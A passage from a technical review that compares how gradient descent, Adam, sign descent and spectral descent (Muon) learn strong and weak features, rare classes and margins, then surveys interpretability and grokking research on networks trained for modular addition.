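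In the example with strengths 3 and 1, the weak mode finishes at $t = 1$. The strong mode has also reached a strength of 1 by then, a third of its final value, and finishes at $t = 1.73$.

Setting every rate to one removes the factor $b$, which caused the plateaus, and the factor $s$, which favoured strong modes. Near the saddle at the origin, for instance, the gradient is tiny, but a spectral step is as long there as anywhere else.

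The two optimisers also pass through different networks during training. Gradient descent passes close to the saddle with mode strengths (3, 0). Spectral descent passes through (1, 1), where the weak mode is correct and the strong mode is still too small. At any moment, each mode's strength under spectral descent is its target value or a shared limit, whichever is smaller, so the network has full rank from the beginning.

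Sign descent is equivalent to setting the gradient matrices' singular values to one when each mode corresponds to a single weight in each layer, because those matrices are then diagonal. This suggests that Adam also doesn't learn the strongest modes first. When modes are spread over many weights, the two methods differ, and Dragutinović and colleagues say Adam's path is then hard to derive.

With steps of finite size, spectral descent can keep overshooting its target, because orthogonalisation turns even the small error left in a nearly learned mode into a full-sized step. Dragutinović and colleagues observed the learned strengths oscillating around their targets in simulations, and adding momentum did not stop the oscillation. The network still ended near the right solution, but they suspect that Muon could be less robust at high learning rates in harder problems.

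### What can be compared between optimisers

The time units above are not comparable with those of gradient flow. In one unit of time, gradient flow moves the weights by an amount that depends on the gradient, while spectral flow moves every unfinished direction by one. Multiplying the loss by ten therefore makes gradient flow finish ten times sooner but does not change how long spectral flow takes. People also tune the learning rate separately for each optimiser. We can still compare the order in which each optimiser learns the modes and the ratios between the times it takes to learn them.

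The table gives the time at which each mode reaches half its final strength. The one-layer networks start from zero, and the others start with a strength of 0.001 in each mode.

| Layers | Gradient flow: strong mode, weak mode | Spectral flow: strong mode, weak mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69, 0.69 | 1.50, 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33, 3.45 | 1.19, 0.68 |
| 3 | 3.1, 9.1 | 1.04, 0.69 |

Adding layers spreads out the modes' finishing times under gradient flow and brings them closer together under spectral flow. Vasudeva and colleagues showed that, for spectral descent from small weights with $L$ layers and white inputs, a mode of strength $s$ finishes in a time proportional to $s^{1/L}$. A mode of strength 3 therefore takes 3 times as long as a mode of strength 1 with one layer, 1.73 times as long with two, and 1.32 times as long with four.

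The starting scale also matters much less for spectral flow. Reducing the starting strength to one millionth roughly doubles the two-layer times under gradient flow, but raises them only to 1.22 and 0.71 under spectral flow.

These results assume aligned starting weights, which is harder to justify for spectral descent. Gradient flow from small random weights tends to align them, because the fastest-growing direction soon dominates, but under spectral descent no direction grows fastest. Even so, the simulations by Dragutinović and colleagues, which started from small random weights, stayed close to the theory.

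### Common and rare classes

A one-layer model shows which classes benefit when all modes grow at the same rate. Vasudeva and colleagues study a classification problem in which the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with variance 0.125 in each direction. The centres of the clouds are at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another. The three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. The model's weight matrix starts at zero and is trained to minimise squared error.

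Each class gives one mode. If the class has share $p$, the correlation between its label and the inputs is $p$, and the inputs have a second moment (average squared value) of $p + 0.125$ along its direction. With step size $\eta$, the weight $\alpha$ of the mode after $t$ steps is

$$\alpha_{\text{GD}} = \frac{p}{p+0.125}\Big(1 - \big(1-\eta(p+0.125)\big)^t\Big), \qquad \alpha_{\text{spectral}} = \min\Big(\eta t,\ \frac{p}{p+0.125}\Big).$$

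Gradient descent and spectral descent both end at 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62 for the three classes. At a step size of 0.01, spectral descent reaches these values near steps 80, 71 and 62, so it finishes the rarest class first. Gradient descent reaches 95 per cent of them near steps 478, 703 and 920, and gets there last for the rarest class.

We can conclude little from the difference in the number of steps, for the reasons above. A fairer comparison stops both methods at the same average loss. After 40 steps, spectral descent has a loss of 0.21 on every class. Gradient descent reaches an average of 0.21 after about 158 steps, but its losses on the three classes are 0.15, 0.24 and 0.31. At the same average loss, gradient descent therefore fits the rare classes worse than spectral descent does.

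Under spectral descent, stopping early can give a lower loss on the rarest class than training to the end. The loss on this class is lowest near step 62, at 0.145, then rises to 0.169 because the weights of the other two classes are still growing and pass input noise into every output. Under gradient descent, it falls steadily to the same 0.169.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that spectral flow has a lower loss on the rarest class than gradient flow, and that the gap grows at least linearly until spectral flow has fitted that class. The theorem compares the two at equal times, so the gap reflects differences in both speed and bias. The theorem also requires a very rare class. With three classes and the noise level above, its simplified version applies only if the smallest class has less than 1.7 per cent of the data. A second theorem replaces gradient flow with a version whose steps have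 length one. This removes only part of the speed advantage, since a spectral step in a problem with $k$ classes is $\sqrt{k}$ times as long. The comparison at equal loss is better evidence that the bias itself matters.

In simulations of the same model, Muon with momentum 0.9 followed spectral descent closely. Adam and sign descent were also more balanced than gradient descent, but less balanced than spectral descent.

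### Where training ends on separable data

In this one-layer model, the optimisers take different paths to the same solution. In classification, the choice of optimiser can also affect the direction in which the weights grow as the loss approaches zero. Earlier theory for this case, including work by Gunasekar and colleagues, mostly covered two classes or the exponential loss. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended it to several classes and to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

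With several classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. Each optimiser approaches the largest possible margin relative to the size of the weights, measured in that optimiser's own norm.

| Optimiser | Norm that defines the margin | How fast the remaining gap shrinks after $t$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Frobenius | $1/\log t$ |
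| Sign descent | max | $1/\sqrt{t}$ |
| Adam without its stability constant | max | $1/t^{1/3}$ |
| Spectral descent | spectral | $1/\sqrt{t}$ |

The first row is an older result by Soudry and colleagues (2018). At the rate it gives, halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. Convergence is slow because the gradient shrinks, not because of the Frobenius norm, and dividing the gradient by its length makes convergence much faster.

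The results of Fan and colleagues hold for a linear classifier trained on data that it can classify perfectly. Training must use all the data at every step, with a learning rate that decays towards zero. For Adam, the proof also assumes that no entry of the first gradient is zero, and it omits the tiny constant that Adam adds to its denominator. When Fan and colleagues restored the constant in experiments, Adam first moved towards the max-norm solution, then drifted towards the gradient descent solution once the gradients had become small relative to the constant. They consider this second phase unrealistically long for normal training.

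Wu and colleagues found that Muon's own stability constant has a similar effect. Their analysis shows that removing the constant may not bring back the spectral solution, because a few Newton–Schulz rounds only roughly equalise the singular values. For a single training example, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the Frobenius solution has diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and the spectral solution has equal weights. Muon's default five rounds, with no constant and no momentum, give a ratio of 0.62 to 1, so the input direction with the smaller entry gets the larger weight. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral solution by slowly increasing the number of rounds during training.

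These theorems establish which margin each method eventually maximises, but not which classifier does best on new data. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this on a linear problem with 100 examples and 20 classes of very unequal size. They set the learning rates so that the training losses of the three methods fell at similar speeds. Each method converged towards its own largest margin, as the theory predicts. But across all methods and stopping points, stopping spectral descent early gave the highest accuracy, both on the worst class and on average over classes.

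### Adam in a small nonlinear network

A linear model can learn only straight boundaries, so it can't be used to test whether an optimiser tends to produce simple or complicated ones. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent and Adam in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

The inputs have two useful coordinates. The negative class is one cluster on the left, at $(-\mu_3, 0)$. The positive class has two clusters on the right, at $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ and $(\mu_1, -\mu_2)$. The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary also uses the second and bends around the negative cluster.

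Under gradient flow, every hidden unit's weights turn towards $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$, so the network ends up using only the first coordinate and its boundary is a vertical line. Under sign descent, the units that push the output towards the positive class turn towards $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$, depending on which side of the horizontal axis they started on. The second entry of their gradient never vanishes, and sign descent takes steps of the same size in both coordinates. For the units that push the output towards the negative class, the second gradient entry changes sign at every step, so the steps in that coordinate cancel and the units point along $(-1, 0)$.

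These directions determine the boundary. If half of the positive units point each way, the network's output is proportional to

$$\tfrac12\max(0, x_1+x_2) + \tfrac12\max(0, x_1-x_2) - \max(0, -x_1),$$

which is zero along $x_1 = -|x_2|/3$, a line with a bend at the origin. In one of the paper's simulations, the positive clusters are at (0.225, ±0.3), the negative cluster is at (−0.375, 0), and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The straight boundary then misclassifies about 0.6 per cent of new inputs and the bent one about 0.07 per cent.

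The theorems assume unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a linear loss, which never levels off however well the network does. They also cover sign descent rather than Adam itself. The proof for Adam with momentum applies only to a simpler problem with vanishing noise and infinitely many hidden units. In simulations with the Gaussian clusters, Adam's units ended in the same three directions as sign descent's.

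The paper also reports that Adam generalised better than SGD on six benchmarks with spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In the Waterbirds images, for example, the background usually matches the type of bird. The paper does not conclude that Adam is always better, and notes that a bias towards simple solutions can help generalisation. Later experiments on Muon found that this bias helped in some cases and hurt in others.

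### When the rare feature is the useful one

Vasudeva and colleagues compared Muon with two momentum methods that use the other norms, normalised momentum descent and Signum, on a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds. The network had to decide whether a digit was below 5, and in 99 per cent of the training images the background colour matched the answer. All three methods learned to classify images with the usual colour almost perfectly. On images with the opposite colour, where the network had to use the digit's shape, Muon did better, especially early in training. The images' strongest components described their colour, and the digit's shape appeared in weaker ones.

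The result was similar when some classes were rare. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, five classes had 5,000 training images each and the other five had 250 each. After one pass over the data, Muon classified about 20 per cent of the rare-class test images correctly and the other two methods classified less than 10 per cent correctly, though the gap narrowed later. When the classes were equally common, the methods did about equally well early on.

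The optimiser in these experiments ran only one Newton–Schulz round per step, not the usual five. One round turns scaled singular values of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.82 and 0.34, so the update's singular values are closer together than the gradient's but still far from equal. Apparently even this is enough to help the weaker components.

Muon's advantage over SGD was more consistent than its advantage over Adam. Adam was the best method on rare classes when the network had been pretrained on other images, and it beat Muon on MultiNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs. Giving rare groups more weight in the loss can also have the same effect as using Muon. With this correction, normalised momentum descent learned both groups of coloured digits at the same rate, and early in training it outperformed Muon with an unweighted loss. Unlike Muon, though, the correction requires a group label for each example,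 and these labels are often missing.

### When the strong feature is the useful one

Dragutinović and colleagues also added a spurious feature to MNIST, but a much smaller one. Every training image of a given digit had one bright pixel in a position reserved for that digit, so the network could classify the training images by the digit's shape or by the pixel. They trained a small convolutional network with SGD and with Muon, using the best learning rate for each, and tested it on images without the pixel and on images with the wrong pixel.

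SGD relied almost entirely on the digit until its accuracy on images without the pixel had peaked. Muon began to rely on the pixel earlier, and its accuracy on those images peaked at a lower level. On images with the wrong pixel, the final SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network did the opposite. SGD showed no sign of switching to the pixel even in a run ten times as long. A linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer of either network could recover both features, so both networks had learned them but gave them different weights. Adam also did worse than SGD in this test.

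The researchers then varied the pixel's brightness. SGD did better when the pixel was dim, and Muon did better when it was bright. The same reversal occurred when only 90 or 95 per cent of the training images had the pixel.

The two-mode example explains why both verdicts can be right. When gradient descent has learned half of the strong mode, the weak mode makes up about 1 per cent of the total strength learned. When spectral descent has learned half of the strong mode, it has learned all of the weak one, which makes up 40 per cent of the total. This larger share helps if the weak mode is the shape of a digit and the strong mode is a misleading colour, but it hurts if the weak mode is a misleading pixel. The strength of a mode measures its correlation with the label, and making the pixel brighter raises that correlation. At some brightness, the pixel therefore becomes the stronger feature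 and the better optimiser changes.

The linear model explains the order of learning but not why the difference lasts, since with white inputs it has only one solution. In the pixel experiment, either feature is enough to fit the training images, so there are many solutions. The difference probably lasts because a network that has fitted its examples with one feature has little gradient left to move it towards using the other.

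The brightness experiment tests this explanation directly because the researchers changed the brightness while keeping the task the same. The rest of the comparison is less direct, because nobody measured the strength of the colour and the pixel on a common scale, and the two studies used different networks and baselines. The pixel study also reports peak accuracy on a test set without the misleading feature, and someone who lacked such a test set would not know when to stop training.

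### Structure shared between tasks

A strong mode can also be something that many tasks have in common. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a linear network that has seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each kind of input has its own encoder and each kind of output has its own decoder, but all share a hidden layer of 64 by 64 weights. The task is always to turn one of four symbols into one of four vectors, but each kind of input represents the symbols differently.

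The network trained on only 14 of the 49 possible pairs of input kind and output kind. It could fit these by learning the common mapping once or by learning each pair separately, but only the common mapping gives correct answers on the other 35.

Both SGD and spectral descent fitted the training pairs perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right outputs on unseen pairs, and its hidden layer had an approximate rank of four, the dimension of the task. The network trained by spectral descent failed on most unseen pairs, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank. Since both reached the same training loss, training speed cannot explain the result.

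The proposed explanation is again that gradient descent learns faster where the gradient is stronger. A shared representation receives gradients from all 14 training pairs, while one that serves a single pair receives them only from that pair, so the shared one grows much faster and fits the data before the others have developed. Under spectral descent they all grow at the same speed, so which one fits the data first depends on other things, such as the starting weights.

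This argument is less rigorous than the derivation for two modes. Each training step used only one random example from each pair, so the gradients were noisy, and orthogonalisation amplifies weak, noisy directions along with useful ones. Some of the extra rank may come from that noise rather than from the shared representation losing its head start. Repeating the experiment with all the data at every step would help separate the two causes.

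## What do networks learn when trained on modular addition, and how do we know?

The image experiments with coloured digits and bright pixels showed which feature a network relied on, but not how it computed its answer. When a network is trained on modular addition, researchers can often work out the whole computation from its weights.

The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$, where the modulus $p$ is usually a prime, and must output the remainder $a+b \bmod p$. When $p = 7$, for instance, 3 and 5 give 1. The network trains on a fraction of the $p^2$ possible pairs, and researchers test it on the rest.

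With $p = 113$ there are only 12,769 pairs $(a, b)$, each with one exact answer. We also know the symmetry of the task in advance. Raising $a$ by one and lowering $b$ by one never changes the answer, and raising only one of them moves the answer one step round a circle. The input doesn't encode this symmetry, because each number is a separate symbol and 4 is no closer to 3 than to 90.

A network could also fit its training pairs by storing each answer separately, but this would not help it with pairs outside the training set.

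### Addition as rotation

Trained networks learn a rule that represents numbers as angles. The numbers 0 to $p-1$ are spaced equally round a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn returns to the same point, so the sum is reduced modulo $p$. The numbers can also go round the circle more than once. If they go round $k$ times, the frequency is $k$ and the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$.

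A network stores an angle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. It can get the coordinates of the summed angle from the usual identities (writing $w$ for $w_k$):

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc .$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. This last step is easy for a network, since $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are fixed numbers that can serve as output weights. The step before it is harder because it multiplies coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$.

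For $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the angles at frequency 1 are about 154° and 257°. They add up to 411°, or 51° past a full turn, which is the position of the number 1. The table gives the score of every candidate at each of the three available frequencies.

| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
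| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

For addition modulo 7, one frequency is enough to pick the right answer, which scores 1, but the closest wrong answers score 0.62. Different wrong answers come closest at each frequency, so adding the scores from all three frequencies gives the right answer 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

Using several frequencies matters much more when $p$ is larger. When $p = 113$, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and its nearest rival 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. The five frequencies that researchers found in a trained network (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), weighted equally, give the right answer 5 and its best rival 2.59.

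### Reading the algorithm from the weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with AdamW on 30 per cent of the pairs for $p = 113$. The transformer turns each number into an embedding, which is a list of 128 numbers. Attention combines the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, a layer of 512 ReLU units processes the result, and a linear map produces a score for each candidate answer. By the end of training, the transformer answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly.

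A Fourier transform rewrites the embeddings as a sum of waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies for $p = 113$, only six were present with any strength, and later layers made significant use of only five of them.

The same five frequencies appeared in the matrix that turns the ReLU units' outputs into scores. This matrix consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the remainder was less than 0.55 per cent of its size. If the network uses the algorithm above, the ReLU layer has to supply $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ to this matrix. These functions explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the signals that the matrix received.

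Close fits of this kind could still mislead, since a network can contain a wave that has no effect on its answers. The sixth frequency in the embeddings seems to be an example. Nanda and colleagues therefore removed frequencies from the scores and measured the change in loss. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest of the signal was slightly harmful noise. In another test, deleting the ten directions that the output matrix reads from the ReLU layer raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by rating all 113 answers equally likely. These interventions are the best evidence for the mechanism because they test whether the network uses the waves it contains.

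Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers follow its development during training. They defined two progress measures, which track how much of the final mechanism is in place. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the scores. "Excluded loss" is the training loss when those five are removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. Both begin to change well before test accuracy jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures are therefore useful for explaining a run afterwards. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come.

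Other networks also learn this periodic structure. The original study found broadly similar results with other primes and numbers of layers. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, varied where a one-layer transformer applies layer normalisation, which rescales its internal signals. On average over five seeds, every version in their main comparison developed periodic embeddings, though at very different speeds. However, networks with similar embeddings may still use different algorithms, because they can combine the same angles in more than one way.

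### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the algorithm above the "clock" and found that some networks use a different one. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with $p = 59$. The first had ordinary attention, which can multiply information about one number by information about the other. The second had constant attention, which only adds the two embeddings.

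With constant attention, the ReLU layer receives something proportional to the midpoint between the positions of $a$ and $b$ on the circle. The midpoint is

$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so finding the line is enough to find the answer. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, which is why the researchers called this algorithm the "pizza". To use it, the network must double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values can do both, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting score is approximately

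$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$, and it is close to zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then near the centre and the line is hard to identify. With $p = 7$, the pairs (4, 4) and (3, 5) have the same sum. For both pairs, a clock with all three frequencies gives the right answer a score of 3 and the others −0.5. A pizza gives the same scores for (4, 4), but for (3, 5) it gives the right answer 1.75 and the best rival 0.22. The pizza still gets both right because numbers far apart at one frequency are closer together at another.

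This difference lets us tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of embeddings at a time and compared the constant-attention network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. When they kept the three main circles, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 91.4 per cent, while the ordinary network's stayed at 100 per cent. With a single circle, the constant-attention network failed completely at particular values of $a-b$, where the pizza formula predicts a score near zero.

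A further test compared the gradients of an output score with respect to the two embeddings. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect on the score. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

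The researchers also trained networks that blended constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks switched from pizza to clock over a narrow range, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. The change suggested that some networks combined the two, using some circles as clocks and others as pizzas.

These results leave out most of the training runs. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had clearly circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyse.

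### A solution written by hand

One can also start from the algorithm and construct the network. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task exactly in a network with one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. Each hidden unit has a single frequency $w$ and two phases, $\varphi$ and $\psi$, which shift its waves along. Its input is

$$\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\psi).$$

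Squaring this sum produces a product of the two cosines, and

$$2\cos(wa+\varphi)\cos(wb+\psi) = \cos\big(w(a+b)+\varphi+\psi\big) + \cos\big(w(a-b)+\varphi-\psi\big).$$

The first term on the right depends only on $a+b$. If the unit's output weight for candidate $c$ is $\cos(wc+\varphi+\psi)$, this term contributes the required $\cos w(a+b-c)$, plus a wave that depends on the unit's phases. The other terms from squaring also produce waves that depend on the phases. When many units share a frequency but have different phases, these unwanted waves cancel, leaving $\cos w(a+b-c)$.

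In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) calculate that only two fifths of the variation in the hidden units of a network trained on modular addition depends on $a+b$ alone. The rest is a by-product, so a researcher looking for units that represent the sum cleanly would not find them, even though the network's answers are always correct.

Gromov reports that training with various optimisers, with and without regularisation, produces approximately these weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) describes a similar match in a network with 5,000 hidden units, trained with Adam to add four numbers modulo 11. More than one optimiser therefore produces the wave solution, but because the match is approximate, optimisers could still differ in which frequencies they favour and how strongly.

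### Why waves give the largest margin

Gromov's weights show that waves can solve the task, but not why training should arrive at them. Morwani and colleagues (2023) offered a reason based on the margin, here the right answer's lead over its best rival. They considered networks of the same kind, with squared units and no constant terms, and asked which weights give the largest margin for their size. They measured size by

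$$\Big(\sum_i \|\theta_i\|^3\Big)^{1/3},$$

where $\theta_i$ contains all the weights into and out of hidden unit $i$, and $\|\theta_i\|$ is its ordinary length.

The theorem, as *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates it, applies when the network has at least $4(p-1)$ hidden units. In every network with the largest possible margin, each unit uses a single frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its two input phases. Together, the units use all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies. These are the same kind of weights as Gromov's.

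The power of three matches the way the network computes, since doubling all the weights of one unit multiplies both its contribution to the scores and its cubed length by eight. A unit's contribution relative to its cubed length therefore depends on the pattern of its weights, not their overall size. A single wave is the most efficient pattern. But if every unit used the same wave, the nearest rival would score almost as high as the right answer, so the best network spreads its weight over all the frequencies. Every wrong answer is then equally far behind the right one, as the last column of the table for $p = 7$ shows.

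The theorem assumes that training covers all $p^2$ pairs, so it does not address how a network generalises to pairs it has not seen. It also describes the best solution but not when its structure forms, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out. The theorem measures size with a different norm from the three that the earlier results on linear classifiers link to gradient descent, sign descent and spectral descent. To conclude that a particular optimiser is biased towards waves, one would also have to show that it maximises the margin in this norm, or that the maximum-margin solution is the same in the optimiser's own norm.

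The trained transformer also differs in using 5 of its 56 frequencies instead of all of them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, traced this difference to the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned nearly all the available frequencies, about half as many as the modulus. Adding trainable embeddings or another hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and the researchers say they do not know why.

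### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues also argue that the clock, the pizza and the hand-built solution are versions of one scheme, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem applies when a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor. For example, 15 is 3 times 5. Several numbers below 15 leave remainder 2 on division by 3, and several leave remainder 4 on division by 5, but only 14 does both.

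A prime such as 59 or 113 cannot be split this way, but frequencies can play a similar role. Each frequency arranges the numbers round the circle in a different order, and a ReLU unit with that frequency responds to answers that are close together in that order. In the example with $p = 7$, the right answer's neighbours are 0 and 2 at frequency 1, 4 and 5 at frequency 2, and 3 and 6 at frequency 3, so only the right answer scores well at all three.

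This account explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for a modulus $n$ and $m$ frequencies chosen at random, every wrong answer trails the right one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 113$, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores more than 10% below the right one. For a modulus ten times larger, six are enough. In experiments with many moduli, the number of frequencies networks learned also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

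The researchers tested networks with one to four layers, both with and without attention. In the first layer, the input to almost every unit was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ of the same frequency, and in many settings replacing the units with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the numbers into exact remainder classes. But they often learned only one such frequency, together with others that did not match a factor, so the researchers dropped their original hypothesis that networks learn the exact theorem.

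The evidence for a common scheme is good, but the scheme is very general. It requires several frequencies, with units at different phases for each, and does not specify how the network combines the two numbers. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. The clock and pizza algorithms can therefore both fit the scheme while computing the sum differently.

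Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the clock does not occur naturally and that networks with ordinary and constant attention use the same algorithm. They trained 703 networks of each architecture and looked at the signals entering the first ReLU layer. With both kinds of attention, these signals formed the pizza's disc of midpoints. They found the same disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock, which seriously undermines the claim that attention alone completes the multiplication.

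The theoretical argument is weaker evidence against the clock than this measurement, because its theorem assumes that each unit's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, which already excludes a clock. The assumption is also not exact for ordinary attention. An appendix to the paper reports that some units in those networks receive an additional signal that depends on the sum.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also repeated the two tests from the original pizza study. One measures the similarity of the gradients, and the other measures how little the right answer's score depends on $a-b$. They compared architectures using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. The two kinds of attention were 0.78 apart on the gradient test and 0.21 apart on the other, while the most dissimilar pairs of architectures were 1.35 and 1.25 apart. The paper calls the first gap "very strong".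 Some of the gap may come from the learning rate and weight decay, which differed between the two kinds of attention.

The pure clock is probably an idealisation. Networks with ordinary attention seem to start from the same midpoints as the pizza algorithm and add some multiplication through attention, so they fall between the two. Trained networks use waves at several frequencies and add together the resulting scores, but they vary in how they combine $a$ and $b$. It is still unclear whether the networks with non-circular embeddings follow this scheme, because the earlier study classified networks by their embeddings and the later ones by their hidden units.

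Two networks can answer all 3,481 pairs for $p = 59$ correctly and still have different weaknesses, even if the differences are a matter of degree. One is equally confident about every pair with the same sum, while the other is less confident when the two numbers are far apart on its circles and makes more errors when some circles are missing. Accuracy alone would not reveal this, so a comparison of optimisers on this task has to look at the frequencies each network uses and at how its scores vary with $a-b$. The architecture caused the difference in the clock and pizza experiments, which do not establish whether changing only the optimiser would have a similar effect.

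## Why does generalisation come late on modular addition?

A network that learns modular addition usually gets all its training pairs right long before it can answer unseen pairs. During this delay, its weights move from a solution that memorises the training pairs to the wave solution, which also fits them perfectly. Something in the training must favour the wave solution, and the optimiser is one of the possible causes.

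### The 2022 experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights to fill in the missing entries of tables such as $a+b$ or $a/b$ modulo 97. In their best-known run, they trained the network on half the division table, using Adam without weight decay. The network fitted the training pairs in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to approach 100 per cent.

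Division modulo a prime is nearly the same task as modular addition. Every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so dividing means subtracting exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is $3^3$, 2 is $3^2$, and $6/2 = 3^1$. The network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so apart from the zeros, division modulo 97 is the same task for it as subtraction modulo 96.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the entries in a harder table, which combines permutations of five objects. Each percentage point of data they removed within that range raised the median time to 99 per cent test accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. Removing five points therefore increased the time five- to eightfold, although fitting the training entries still took only 1,000 to 10,000 steps. With much more data, training and test accuracy rise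 together.

Among the interventions tried on this table, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the others. Yet the division run generalised without any weight decay, and an explanation has to account for both facts.

### Drifting along the perfect fits

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) argues that once a network has fitted its training data, weight decay moves its weights along the set of perfect fits, in the direction that shrinks them fastest. The paper illustrates this with a linear model with three weights that should learn to add three numbers. Its only training example is the input (1, 1, 1) with target 3, so any weights on the plane $w_1+w_2+w_3=3$ fit perfectly.

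We can solve this model under gradient flow with squared error. Suppose it starts at (3, −3, 0) and has a small weight decay $\lambda$. Then

$$w(t) \approx (1-e^{-3t})\,(1,1,1) + e^{-\lambda t}\,(3,-3,0).$$

Only the first part affects the output on the training example, because the entries of (3, −3, 0) add up to zero. The second part affects the output on other inputs, and only weight decay removes it. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the training error halves every 0.23 time units, while the second part halves every 69. By time 2, the model fits its training example to within 1 per cent, but on the input (2, 1, 0) it outputs 5.9 instead of 3. That output does not come within 1 per cent of 3 until about time 430.

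Halving $\lambda$ doubles the delay. Doubling the starting weights adds just 69 time units, since the delay depends on the logarithm of their size. A model whose weights start at zero has no delay, because weight decay has nothing to remove.

In a nonlinear network the set of perfect fits is curved, so the drift follows a curved path. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses this case. Training first converges quickly to the solution that lazy training would give. It then slowly reduces the norm, which leads to the solution characteristic of rich training.

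Norm minimisation explains why the network changes late, but not why the change improves the network. If the intended rule were "three times the first input", the correct weights would be (3, 0, 0), and weight decay would move a model from those weights to (1, 1, 1).

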